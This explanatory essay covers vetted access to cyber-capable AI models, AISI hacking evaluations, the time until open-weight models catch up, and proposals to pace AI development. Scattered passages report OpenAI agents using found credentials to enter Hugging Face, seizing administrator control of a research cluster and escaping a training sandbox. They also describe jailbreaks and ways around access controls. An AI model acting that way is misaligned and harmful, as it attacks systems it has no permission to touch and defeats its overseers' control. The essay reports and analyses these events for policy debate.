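Until October, Anthropic ran the Cyber Verification Program alongside Glasswing. The verification program loosened the filters on the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models for approved security professionals. On October 6 the company combined the two programs, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The new program has three tiers, all including Mythos. Higher tiers allow more offensive work, such as "red teaming", in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. The terms below come from Anthropic's help page, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

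| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations only | Organizations only |
| Work it unlocks | Responding to incidents, analyzing malware, confirming that a vulnerability is real | Authorized test attacks, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorized test attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
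| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Every tier prohibits some uses, including extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and flooding a service with traffic to knock it offline. Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members to Specialized Access without asking them to reapply. It thinks most other operators of critical infrastructure belong in Defense Access because they defend systems more than they attack them.

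Glasswing had about 200 organizations in June. The help page gives no total for the wider program, but high demand is delaying Red Team reviews. On November 30 Anthropic also opened Mythos 5.2 to verified US public-sector teams in AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud for government work. *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026), the company's announcement, reports that some members of its earlier restricted program found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. At the consulting firm Booz Allen, one analyst used Mythos Preview to review eight production systems in twelve days, which the firm said would otherwise have taken a larger team several months.

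### From application to answer

Vetting begins with an identity check. An individual shows Anthropic a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization also supplies its legal name, address and registration number, and one of its account administrators submits a single application for all its staff.

The applicant then explains what the access is for. Defense Access requires a description of the security work and a declaration that the organization uses certain basic protections. For Red Team Access, Anthropic wants evidence that the applicant tests systems professionally and with permission. A company's own testing team must do the following:

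- prove that the company has an established security program, for example with a recognized certificate or a paid scheme for reporting bugs that has run for at least a year;
- name the team and its leader, and give its approximate size;
- confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance;
- document its skills with certifications, published work or a redacted test report.

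An outside testing firm may need only one credential, such as a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they have authority to test critical systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each of these applicants in depth.

Approval applies to an account, and on most business products it takes effect only after an administrator assigns it to particular staff. If a company using Anthropic's developer console exceeds the limit on Red Team or Specialized users, all its workspaces lose the special access until it removes the extra people. Anthropic also sets login rules, because anyone who stole an approved user's credentials would get the same access. OpenAI's agents similarly used working credentials they had found online to get into Hugging Face. Defense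 Access currently requires multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and software keys that expire within seven days. From December 15, 2026, members must use a phishing-resistant login method and stop using these keys.

Classifiers still check a vetted user's requests, but the user's tier determines how much security work they let through. Anthropic warns that the classifiers will sometimes block work that the tier permits.

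Automated systems also flag suspicious use, and by default the program requires that people be able to review the flagged material, so members must let Anthropic keep their data. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it set the retention period at 30 days in almost all cases, and promised to log every time a person looked at the data and not to train models on it. Retention is a drawback for security teams, whose requests may describe unpatched holes in their own systems. Some organizations are exempt from retention, and Anthropic is preparing a system that will let eligible customers store the data in cloud infrastructure they control.

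Anthropic can, at its sole discretion, narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. It can enforce this because it hosts the model. Approval covers work on the member's own systems, and a security firm that uses the model for clients without separate permission can lose its membership. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

The lowest tier relies heavily on what applicants say about themselves. A company seeking Defense Access must prove that it exists, but it describes its own security work and vouches for its own protections. This check ties a real person or company to every request, which should deter people who fear getting caught. It would do less to stop a criminal with a stolen identity or a government agency using a front company, so in those cases the filters and the review of flagged use matter more than the application.

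### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with an automated identity check. It later added tiers for users willing to prove they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In April it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model tuned to refuse less defensive work, such as taking a finished program apart to see how it works. A third-party summary, *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders*, describes an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI has named US Bank and the security companies SpecterOps and Zscaler among the participants. It also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute to test its abilities and safeguards.

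The program is now called Daybreak Access and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, including finding vulnerabilities and checking that patches work. Daybreak Red adds models OpenAI trained specifically for cybersecurity, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it introduced in August for authorized vulnerability research and security testing. Anthropic, by contrast, offers the same models in every tier and varies the filters.

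Individuals who want access must pass a government ID check and further "know your customer" checks, like those banks make. Since September 1 they have also had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device. Members who don't comply can still use ChatGPT, but only with the standard level of access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Companies apply by filling in a form about their identity, their relationship with OpenAI and their planned use of the models. Their answers and assurances become part of their contract with OpenAI, so a false statement could put them in breach of it.

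GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the general version helps with defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for security problems, but will not create exploits. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring that can stop apparently unauthorized activity.

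Even approved members of a vetted program had to wait for Astra's most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI planned to give these functions first to a group of testers and then extend them through Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would widen access once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration" between helping defenders and limiting misuse.

### A hypothetical example

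Suppose a hospital runs a website where patients read their test results. An automated scan reports that a patient might be able to open someone else's record by changing a number in the web address. The hospital's security engineer asks Claude for help. This example is invented, but the rules are those of Anthropic's program.

She uses Fable 5.2 on the general tier. She pastes in the code and asks whether the flaw is there and how to fix it. Anthropic allows all users to review code and patch known issues, so the model should be able to point out the missing check and write a patch. She then asks for a script that tries to open other patients' records on a test copy of the site, because she wants proof before she takes the booking system offline. Anthropic's filters are likely to block this request, since the same script could be used to steal records. She has a patch, but she must find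 another way to show that the flaw was real and that the patch fixes it.

The hospital then applies for Defense Access. It passes the business check, describes the engineer's work and confirms that its accounts have the required protections. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Once the hospital is approved, an administrator assigns the permission to the engineer, and she sends the same request to Mythos 5.2. Defense Access covers confirming a vulnerability, so the model can write the script, and she runs it on the test copy before and after applying the patch. Anthropic keeps a record of the exchange, and a reviewer may read it if an automated system flags it.

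Her permission does not cover a tool that uses the flaw to break into the hospital's network and spread from machine to machine. That is offensive work, which belongs in Red Team Access. A hospital without its own testing team would struggle to qualify, and if it hired an outside firm, that firm would have to apply. Ransomware, a program that locks the records and demands a ransom, is prohibited in every tier. According to Anthropic's July help page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, writing ransomware is almost always malicious and has little or no defensive use, so the company does not lift that block for approved users.

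### Who is left out?

When Glasswing began, the named partners were mostly large technology companies. The website Tech Jack Solutions pointed out that the confirmed coalition lacked independent researchers and critical infrastructure operators, and that companies considering joining did not know the criteria for access. Anthropic has since addressed much of this criticism. It brought in power, water and healthcare organizations in June, and since October individual researchers have been able to apply for Defense Access under published rules.

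Open-source maintainers have a particular claim to access because companies and governments worldwide depend on code that these maintainers may look after in their spare time. Anthropic let them apply through a separate program from the start, and it now lists them among the people Defense Access is for. They still need a paid account, and Anthropic's donations and credits meet only part of their needs. A maintainer who receives hundreds of reports from other people's AI models also needs time to check them. In June, Anthropic said it was discussing with outside groups how to expand the review and patching of open-source software.

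Small security firms have more trouble getting access than large ones. A testing firm without one of the standard credentials can still get Red Team Access, but it must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive security certifications and produce a recent client reference or a similar document. A tester who works alone cannot apply for that tier. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products in which a firm's customers give Mythos their own instructions, although by December it had begun to accept some defensive products that are more restricted. These rules have a plausible security purpose, since a new one-person firm is easy to fake, but they leave some honest testers with weaker tools than their larger competitors have.

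Foreign organizations have had less predictable access than American ones. Glasswing had members in more than 15 countries by June, but before October only some vetted US organizations could use Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum. In an October version of its help page, Anthropic said it considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities or compel the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious with companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. A foreign government agency could have trouble on several of these grounds even if it only wanted to protect its own networks. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organizations eligible, in the United States and abroad. OpenAI has also tightened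 its restrictions on "high-risk entities and jurisdictions", according to *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members*, a post by Yubico, which makes hardware security keys.

TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that Astra's staggered release also drew complaints from ordinary customers who could not yet get the model, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized and promised broader access soon. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might flag legitimate activity by mistake, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

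Outsiders have little way to judge whether the companies choose fairly. OpenAI presented identity checks as an objective way to avoid arbitrary gatekeeping, yet it declined to name the organizations that first received Astra's advanced cyber functions. Anthropic publishes detailed criteria for Red Team Access but warns that meeting them does not guarantee approval. In July it acknowledged that it would sometimes reject eligible applicants by mistake and offered them an appeal form. Appeals went to Anthropic itself, since neither company has given an independent body the power to overrule its decisions.

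## Does limiting access protect anyone?

Vetting delays honest users and shuts some of them out, so it is justified only if it makes other people safer. Supporters usually argue that it does, because the newest models can find and exploit flaws that older tools and most human attackers would miss. On this argument, vetted defenders who get such a model first have some months to repair software before attackers have anything comparable, so attackers find fewer holes once similar models are available to everyone. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), calls this interval "preparation time".

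Few people expected the restriction to last forever. In April, soon after Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected software vendors, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* mentioned concerns that the model would eventually reach attackers. The argument for restricting access depends only on the restriction lasting long enough for people to install the patches.

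### What can the most capable models do?

AISI measures models' hacking ability in two ways. Narrow tasks test one skill at a time, such as taking a program apart to find a flaw. Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack without help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

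According to AISI, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's 32-step attack test, in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It also completed 73% of expert-level narrow tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's full attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and took over a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10.

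These ranges were fairly easy to attack. AISI had built weaknesses into them for the models to find, and The Decoder noted that they had no active defenders, no security tools and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which it built with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defense agency, reviewed the design. Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It follows standard security practice, and nobody planted a route through it. AISI told each model to break into the network and left it to work out how.

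On December 1, 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 of its runs on the institute's hardest cyber range, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. AISI described this as "original and experimental security research" (CNA, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

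### What does the test mean for real networks?

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests run with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, and cautions that the results do not reflect public use. They indicate what someone could do after stealing the weights or getting around the safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used "jailbreaks" (tricks for getting past a model's refusals) to get help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through. An attacker can keep trying, though each failed attempt gives OpenAI's monitoring another chance to detect the account.

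The other conditions also favored the models. The Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported that the simulated network was smaller than a typical company's and that no security staff were watching it. On a real network, 15 hours of experiments might set off an alarm, as the July attack on Hugging Face eventually did. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to the network than AISI had intended, though it didn't give them login credentials. A real intruder would have to gain that access first, for example by tricking an employee. Many intruders do, so the result is weaker because of the error but still relevant.

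Zero Energy is therefore strong evidence that careful configuration alone will not stop these models once they are inside a network. It does not show whether they could avoid detection, keep their access for weeks or do serious damage. AISI regards the results as a lower limit on the models' ability. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks the newest models could probably break into some British organizations, given the level of security the agency usually sees. His judgment is easier to accept than a claim about well-monitored networks, because many real networks are less secure than Zero Energy.

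A test on real systems produced a less dramatic result. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. That is a large improvement within one model generation, but GPT-6 Astra still failed more than 60% of the challenges.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

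Vetting is useless for a model that anyone can download, so the head start ends, at the latest, when open-weight models catch up. AISI estimates the lag by matching each open-weight model to an older closed model that performs about as well. In July it found that GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 narrow tasks as the best models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

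AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer of them. A model may also stall on a range because it can't sustain a long plan, rather than because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The open models were also cheaper. A full-length range run cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, and AISI got past this by asking again.

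The next open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, at first looked well behind. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it in July and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

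Moonshot released an upgrade, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. The company said it had cut hacking data before it published the weights (Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026)). But on December 8 AISI announced that the model performed about as well at hacking as Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges, the first open-weight model to do so (AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026)).

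Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi completed an attack on a small corporate network called Doing Life in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder version, where Mythos 5 came close. Neither model broke into another target, Zero Energy. Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42, and the model never refused a task. The difference between three successes and two is too small to rank the models. But anyone with suitable hardware can now run a model about as good at these attacks as one that Anthropic released in June only to approved users.

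Kimi's weights came out in November, about five months after Mythos 5 was released in June. Members of Project Glasswing had used Mythos Preview since April, so their head start was closer to seven months. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to reach this level within 6 to 12 months, and the first open-weight model did so slightly before that window.

If a lag of 4 to 7 months also applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027. The NCSC likewise thinks that open-weight models will probably match today's best closed models in 2027. However, AISI's estimate describes past lags, and an unusually large advance in closed models could take longer to copy.

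### Do defenders use the time?

Defenders are finding flaws. The Glasswing partners found thousands in their first two months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that NCSC chief executive Richard Horne, in remarks prepared for a November 3 speech, described big technology providers fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and more than a thousand patches to the Linux kernel in the previous month. AISI also spent two weeks using frontier models to look for flaws in a test copy of its own research platform. It found and fixed several real problems, including a cloud misconfiguration that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

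The argument for restriction is weakest on patching, because a patch protects only the people who install it. Glasswing's members had already found that checking and repairing flaws took longer than finding them. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker whose agent crashes a machine usually loses little, but a hospital whose agent installs a faulty patch may have to cancel appointments.

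In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC's advice after the Zero Energy test, Haigh argues that progress in frontier AI changes the calculation for every organization. The agency recommends redoing risk assessments from 2025 or earlier, patching within hours, disconnecting systems that do not need the internet and retiring old ones that nobody can maintain. Haigh acknowledges that these measures are familiar and that only the urgency is new.

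### What are attackers using?

In September and early November, observers saw record numbers of patches but no matching rise in attacks. On November 24, however, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers using software that was built for authorized security testing and directs AI agents through an attack. They run it on cheap open models or on commercial models, buying access from illegal resellers. According to Newsweek, the FBI warned on December 5 that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October.

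The NCSC also said that attackers were not exploiting any new kinds of weakness, and that the tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. These attackers evidently do not need Astra or Mythos, so restricting those models does little to stop them. A partner's discovery of new flaws also does not help an organization that has not fixed last year's.

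The warnings are consistent with two explanations for the lack of attacks using frontier-level discoveries. Restricting access may be working, or attackers may not need such discoveries while so many old flaws remain open.

### The head start in numbers

A simple calculation shows how finding flaws, spreading repairs and the open-weight lag combine. The numbers here are hypothetical. Suppose defenders get a new model today and take 2 months to find the flaws it can reveal. The repairs then take 9 months to reach all users, so the last user is safe after 11 months. If an open-weight model of the same ability appears after 8 months, some users are exposed for 3 months:

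time to find flaws + time to spread repairs − open-weight lag = 2 + 9 − 8 = 3 months.

If the result is negative, everyone has the repair before the open model is available. The table shows the result for different numbers, assuming that repairs reach users at a steady rate and that attackers can use the flaws as soon as they have the model.

| Hypothetical case | Finding flaws | Spreading repairs | Open-weight lag | Users exposed for | Users without repairs when attackers get the model |
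|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the model at once | 2 months | 9 months | None | 11 months | All |
| Example above | 2 months | 9 months | 8 months | 3 months | One third |
| Shorter lag | 2 months | 9 months | 5 months | 6 months | Two thirds |
| Shorter lag, faster repairs | 2 months | 3 months | 5 months | None | None |

Restricting access helps whenever the lag is more than zero, even if it does not protect everyone. By the same calculation, getting repairs to users a month sooner is worth as much as delaying the open model by a month. The speed of repairs is up to software makers and their customers, while no single company or government controls the lag.

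The real position is worse than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, publishing a patch also tells attackers where to look, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program. They then need only a model that can turn a known flaw into a working attack, which is easier than finding the flaw. The danger to people who are slow to install updates can start on the day the patch comes out. Second, the process starts again with each new model. Both Astra models found ways through Zero Energy that Mythos 5 had not, so software that defenders have checked with one generation may need checking again with the next.

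### How restriction fails

The calculation treats the open-weight lag as the time until attackers get the model, but some attackers may get equivalent access sooner. The simplest way is to use somebody else's account, either by stealing it or by paying its owner, and the illegal resellers in the NCSC's warning sell this kind of access as a business. Checking the identity of the person who opened an account doesn't tell a developer who is using it. Hardware keys make accounts harder to steal, but they don't stop an approved user from passing along other people's requests for money. Monitoring can catch some of this because a reseller's traffic tends to look different from that of one security team.

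A company can copy a model without access to its weights through a method called distillation. It sends the model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The copy learns only from the original's answers, so filters that block hacking answers also keep them out of the copy's training data. But hacking draws on general skill at programming and at working through long tasks, which a developer can't hide from paying customers. A rival that copies those skills may get some of the hacking ability with them. Distillation requires many requests, so developers look for accounts that appear to be harvesting answers, though someone who spreads the requests over many accounts is harder to spot.

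Theft of the weights would be the worst failure, because the developer would have no more control over the stolen copy than over an open-weight model. The case for restricting access therefore depends partly on the security of the developer's own network. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing took administrator control of a cluster of machines on the company's research network. This suggests that developers' networks might not resist an outside attacker with a similar model very well.

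Developers can delay the copying and theft of their models, but even perfect security would not stop other companies from training comparable models and publishing them.

### The US response

The US government has tried to control both who uses American models and how quickly Chinese companies can build their own. In June it used export controls to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos. The order denied access to some potential attackers, but also to defenders abroad whose software Americans use.

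US rules already limited exports of advanced chips to China, but Chinese developers could still use Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. As of December 3, Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defense bill, The Washington Sun reported.

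The chip rule could lengthen the open-weight lag. Unnamed sources cited by The Business Times say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses its remote access entirely. In the hypothetical example above, three extra months of lag would cover every user. But Moonshot's estimate is secondhand and assumes a complete loss of access, while a licensing rule may allow some. The rule also does nothing about Kimi K3.1 Pro, which people have already downloaded, or about developers outside China that publish weights. Under a separate proposal, governments could use chips to check compliance with an international limit on AI.

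### Concentrated power and blocked research

One objection to restricting access is that it gives a few companies, and the government that regulates them, control over the best tools for attacking and defending computers. Those companies can favor their customers and allies. The June order showed that the US government can cut off a foreign hospital or bank from these tools without finding that the hospital or bank has done anything wrong.

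Defenders of restriction can reply that releasing a model to everyone would also give it to criminals, and that nobody could undo the release if the weights were public. This is a good reason to have some gatekeeper, but a weak reason to let the developer alone decide who gets access. An independent body that heard appeals would answer part of the objection to restricting access without opening the model to everyone.

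The gatekeepers' power also depends on how long open-weight models take to catch up. If they catch up in five months, a company only briefly controls who gets a given level of ability, and the protection this provides is just as brief. If chip controls stretch the lag to two years, both the control and the protection will last longer. People who want a long head start therefore have more reason than others to care about who grants access.

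Restriction also blocks useful research. Hugging Face had to analyze the July attack with an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, because commercial models refused to help. Vetted access could have solved this problem if the company had already had it, since analyzing an incident is ordinary defensive work, but a team under attack may not have two days to wait for approval. AISI points out that some safety research requires access to a model's weights, which vetted access does not provide.

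Some restrictions make no exception for vetted users. Martin reported that Anthropic said on December 8 it would block all customers from using Claude for work on breaking encryption. The US National Security Agency had reportedly urged AI companies to limit this kind of work, after officials warned that new discoveries affected the security of some encryption in use today. Cryptographers judge a system partly by trying to break it, so the ban takes a tool away from the people who would identify which systems need replacing first.

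The best reply is that encryption takes much longer to repair than most software. Replacing a method built into bank cards, phones and government networks can take years, so even with a head start of a few months, most users would still be exposed when a way to break it became known. That supports keeping such discoveries secret for longer, but someone still needs to make them before an attacker does. Under a ban on all customers, that work falls to the AI companies, governments and researchers using other models.

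## What have AI developers proposed to do together?

Restricting access to a finished model gives defenders a few months to prepare, and they have to start again when the next model arrives. In the second half of 2026, AI developers began to discuss slowing the arrival of the next model. In July, employees of the leading companies published the first joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back an international effort to build the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were concerned that recursive self-improvement could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

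A statement by AI staff asking the US for a way to pace AI had 1,134 signatures on July 28 (Stan, 2026), and its page soon listed 1,171. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies.

The signatories asked only for the option to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. They did not say how fast is too fast, what level of capability should trigger a slowdown, who would decide, or how other countries would join. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented that he would like developers to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

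Critics responded within two days. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists their main complaints, including that the signatories were naive about China and that the industry was asking the US government to stop work that AI companies could in theory stop themselves.

### Why won't one company slow down alone?

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A simple game shows why. Two companies must each choose to pace or to race, and each cares only about its own score. The scores are invented, and higher is better.

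| | Company B paces | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A paces** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Company A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

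Now suppose a company loses 2 points whenever it races. Racing against a company that paces earns it 4 − 2 = 2 points, less than the 3 for pacing. Racing against another racer earns it 1 − 2 = −1, less than the 0 for pacing. Pacing is the better choice whatever the other company does, so neither has to trust the other.

The less often inspectors catch racers, the larger the penalty must be to deter racing. In this game racing is worth exactly 1 extra point, so the expected penalty must be more than 1. If inspectors catch a racer with probability *q*, a 2-point penalty has an expected value of 2*q*, and pacing is the better choice only when *q* is above one half. A penalty of 10 would deter racing even if inspectors caught only a little more than one racer in ten.

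The model leaves out a lot. Several companies compete at the frontier, some of them in China, and any company outside the agreement could race without penalty. The companies also choose repeatedly whether to race, so one that paces today can threaten to race tomorrow if its rival cheats. That threat can sometimes sustain an agreement without any outside penalty. The scores might also be wrong. A company that expected reckless development to end in disaster for itself too might value a lone win at 2 rather than 4. It would then prefer to pace if it could be sure its rival was pacing, and inspection alone might be enough to sustain an agreement.

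The table does not include a score for the public, although people outside the companies would bear much of the harm from a disaster and would wait longer for the benefits of better models.

Companies' past behavior partly fits the model. In 2023 a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called for all developers to pause large training runs for six months. It attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no developer paused (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). However, OpenAI says that in September 2026, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, it stopped training and testing its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". A company may accept a short delay to fix a specific failure but still refuse to slow down indefinitely because of problems it expects.

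### Amodei's three steps

Amodei had earlier argued that substantially slowing AI was untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going. In September he changed his position and published a plan. He says he did so because of the attack on Hugging Face and because AI progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly through recursive self-improvement. He wants companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so.

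The first step in Amodei's plan is for every frontier developer to give outside inspectors, called embedded evaluators, continuing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess whether models behave as intended. They would examine training as well as finished models, which matters because OpenAI's agents set up their first message board during training.

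In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei says some forms of this coordination would raise legal difficulties and need government support. In the third step, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. The steps need not happen strictly in order.

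The value of a slowdown depends largely on how developers would use the extra time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks. Slowing down then to study alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He believes today's models are useful enough for this research that one or two more years before the critical stage could greatly reduce the risk.

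This is plausible for failures that researchers can already reproduce, such as the reckless pursuit of a task. It is less certain that lessons from current models will apply to much more capable ones, or that companies would spend the time on safety. Amodei says they must do so, but the limits in his second step would restrict only the rate of progress.

### What happened to the first step?

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. It has begun to carry out the commitment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. The biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluators, and Anthropic was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face.

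METR's six-person team has desks and equipment provided by Anthropic. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions. But it can require the team to remove certain sensitive material, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). In the same article, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

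On November 5, METR published two documents that show the uses and limits of this kind of access. In the first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company is unlikely to volunteer such a finding about itself, and Anthropic did not prevent METR from publishing it.

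The second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which is what a pacing agreement would most need to watch. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to describe what kinds of evidence were missing, and it reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

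Anthropic has a good reason for the redactions, since publishing faster research methods would defeat the purpose of pacing. But the redactions also mean that competitors in a pacing agreement could not check one another's evidence directly. They would have to trust the evaluator's judgment, so the evaluator's independence matters more than it would if the evidence were public.

Critics doubt that the evaluators would be independent. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but rejects his comparison with the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have power because governments require banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what Anthropic's engineers earn, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If they earn as much as the engineers, the money will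 probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic. He expects a relationship like that between the energy company Enron and its auditor Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop Enron's accounting fraud.

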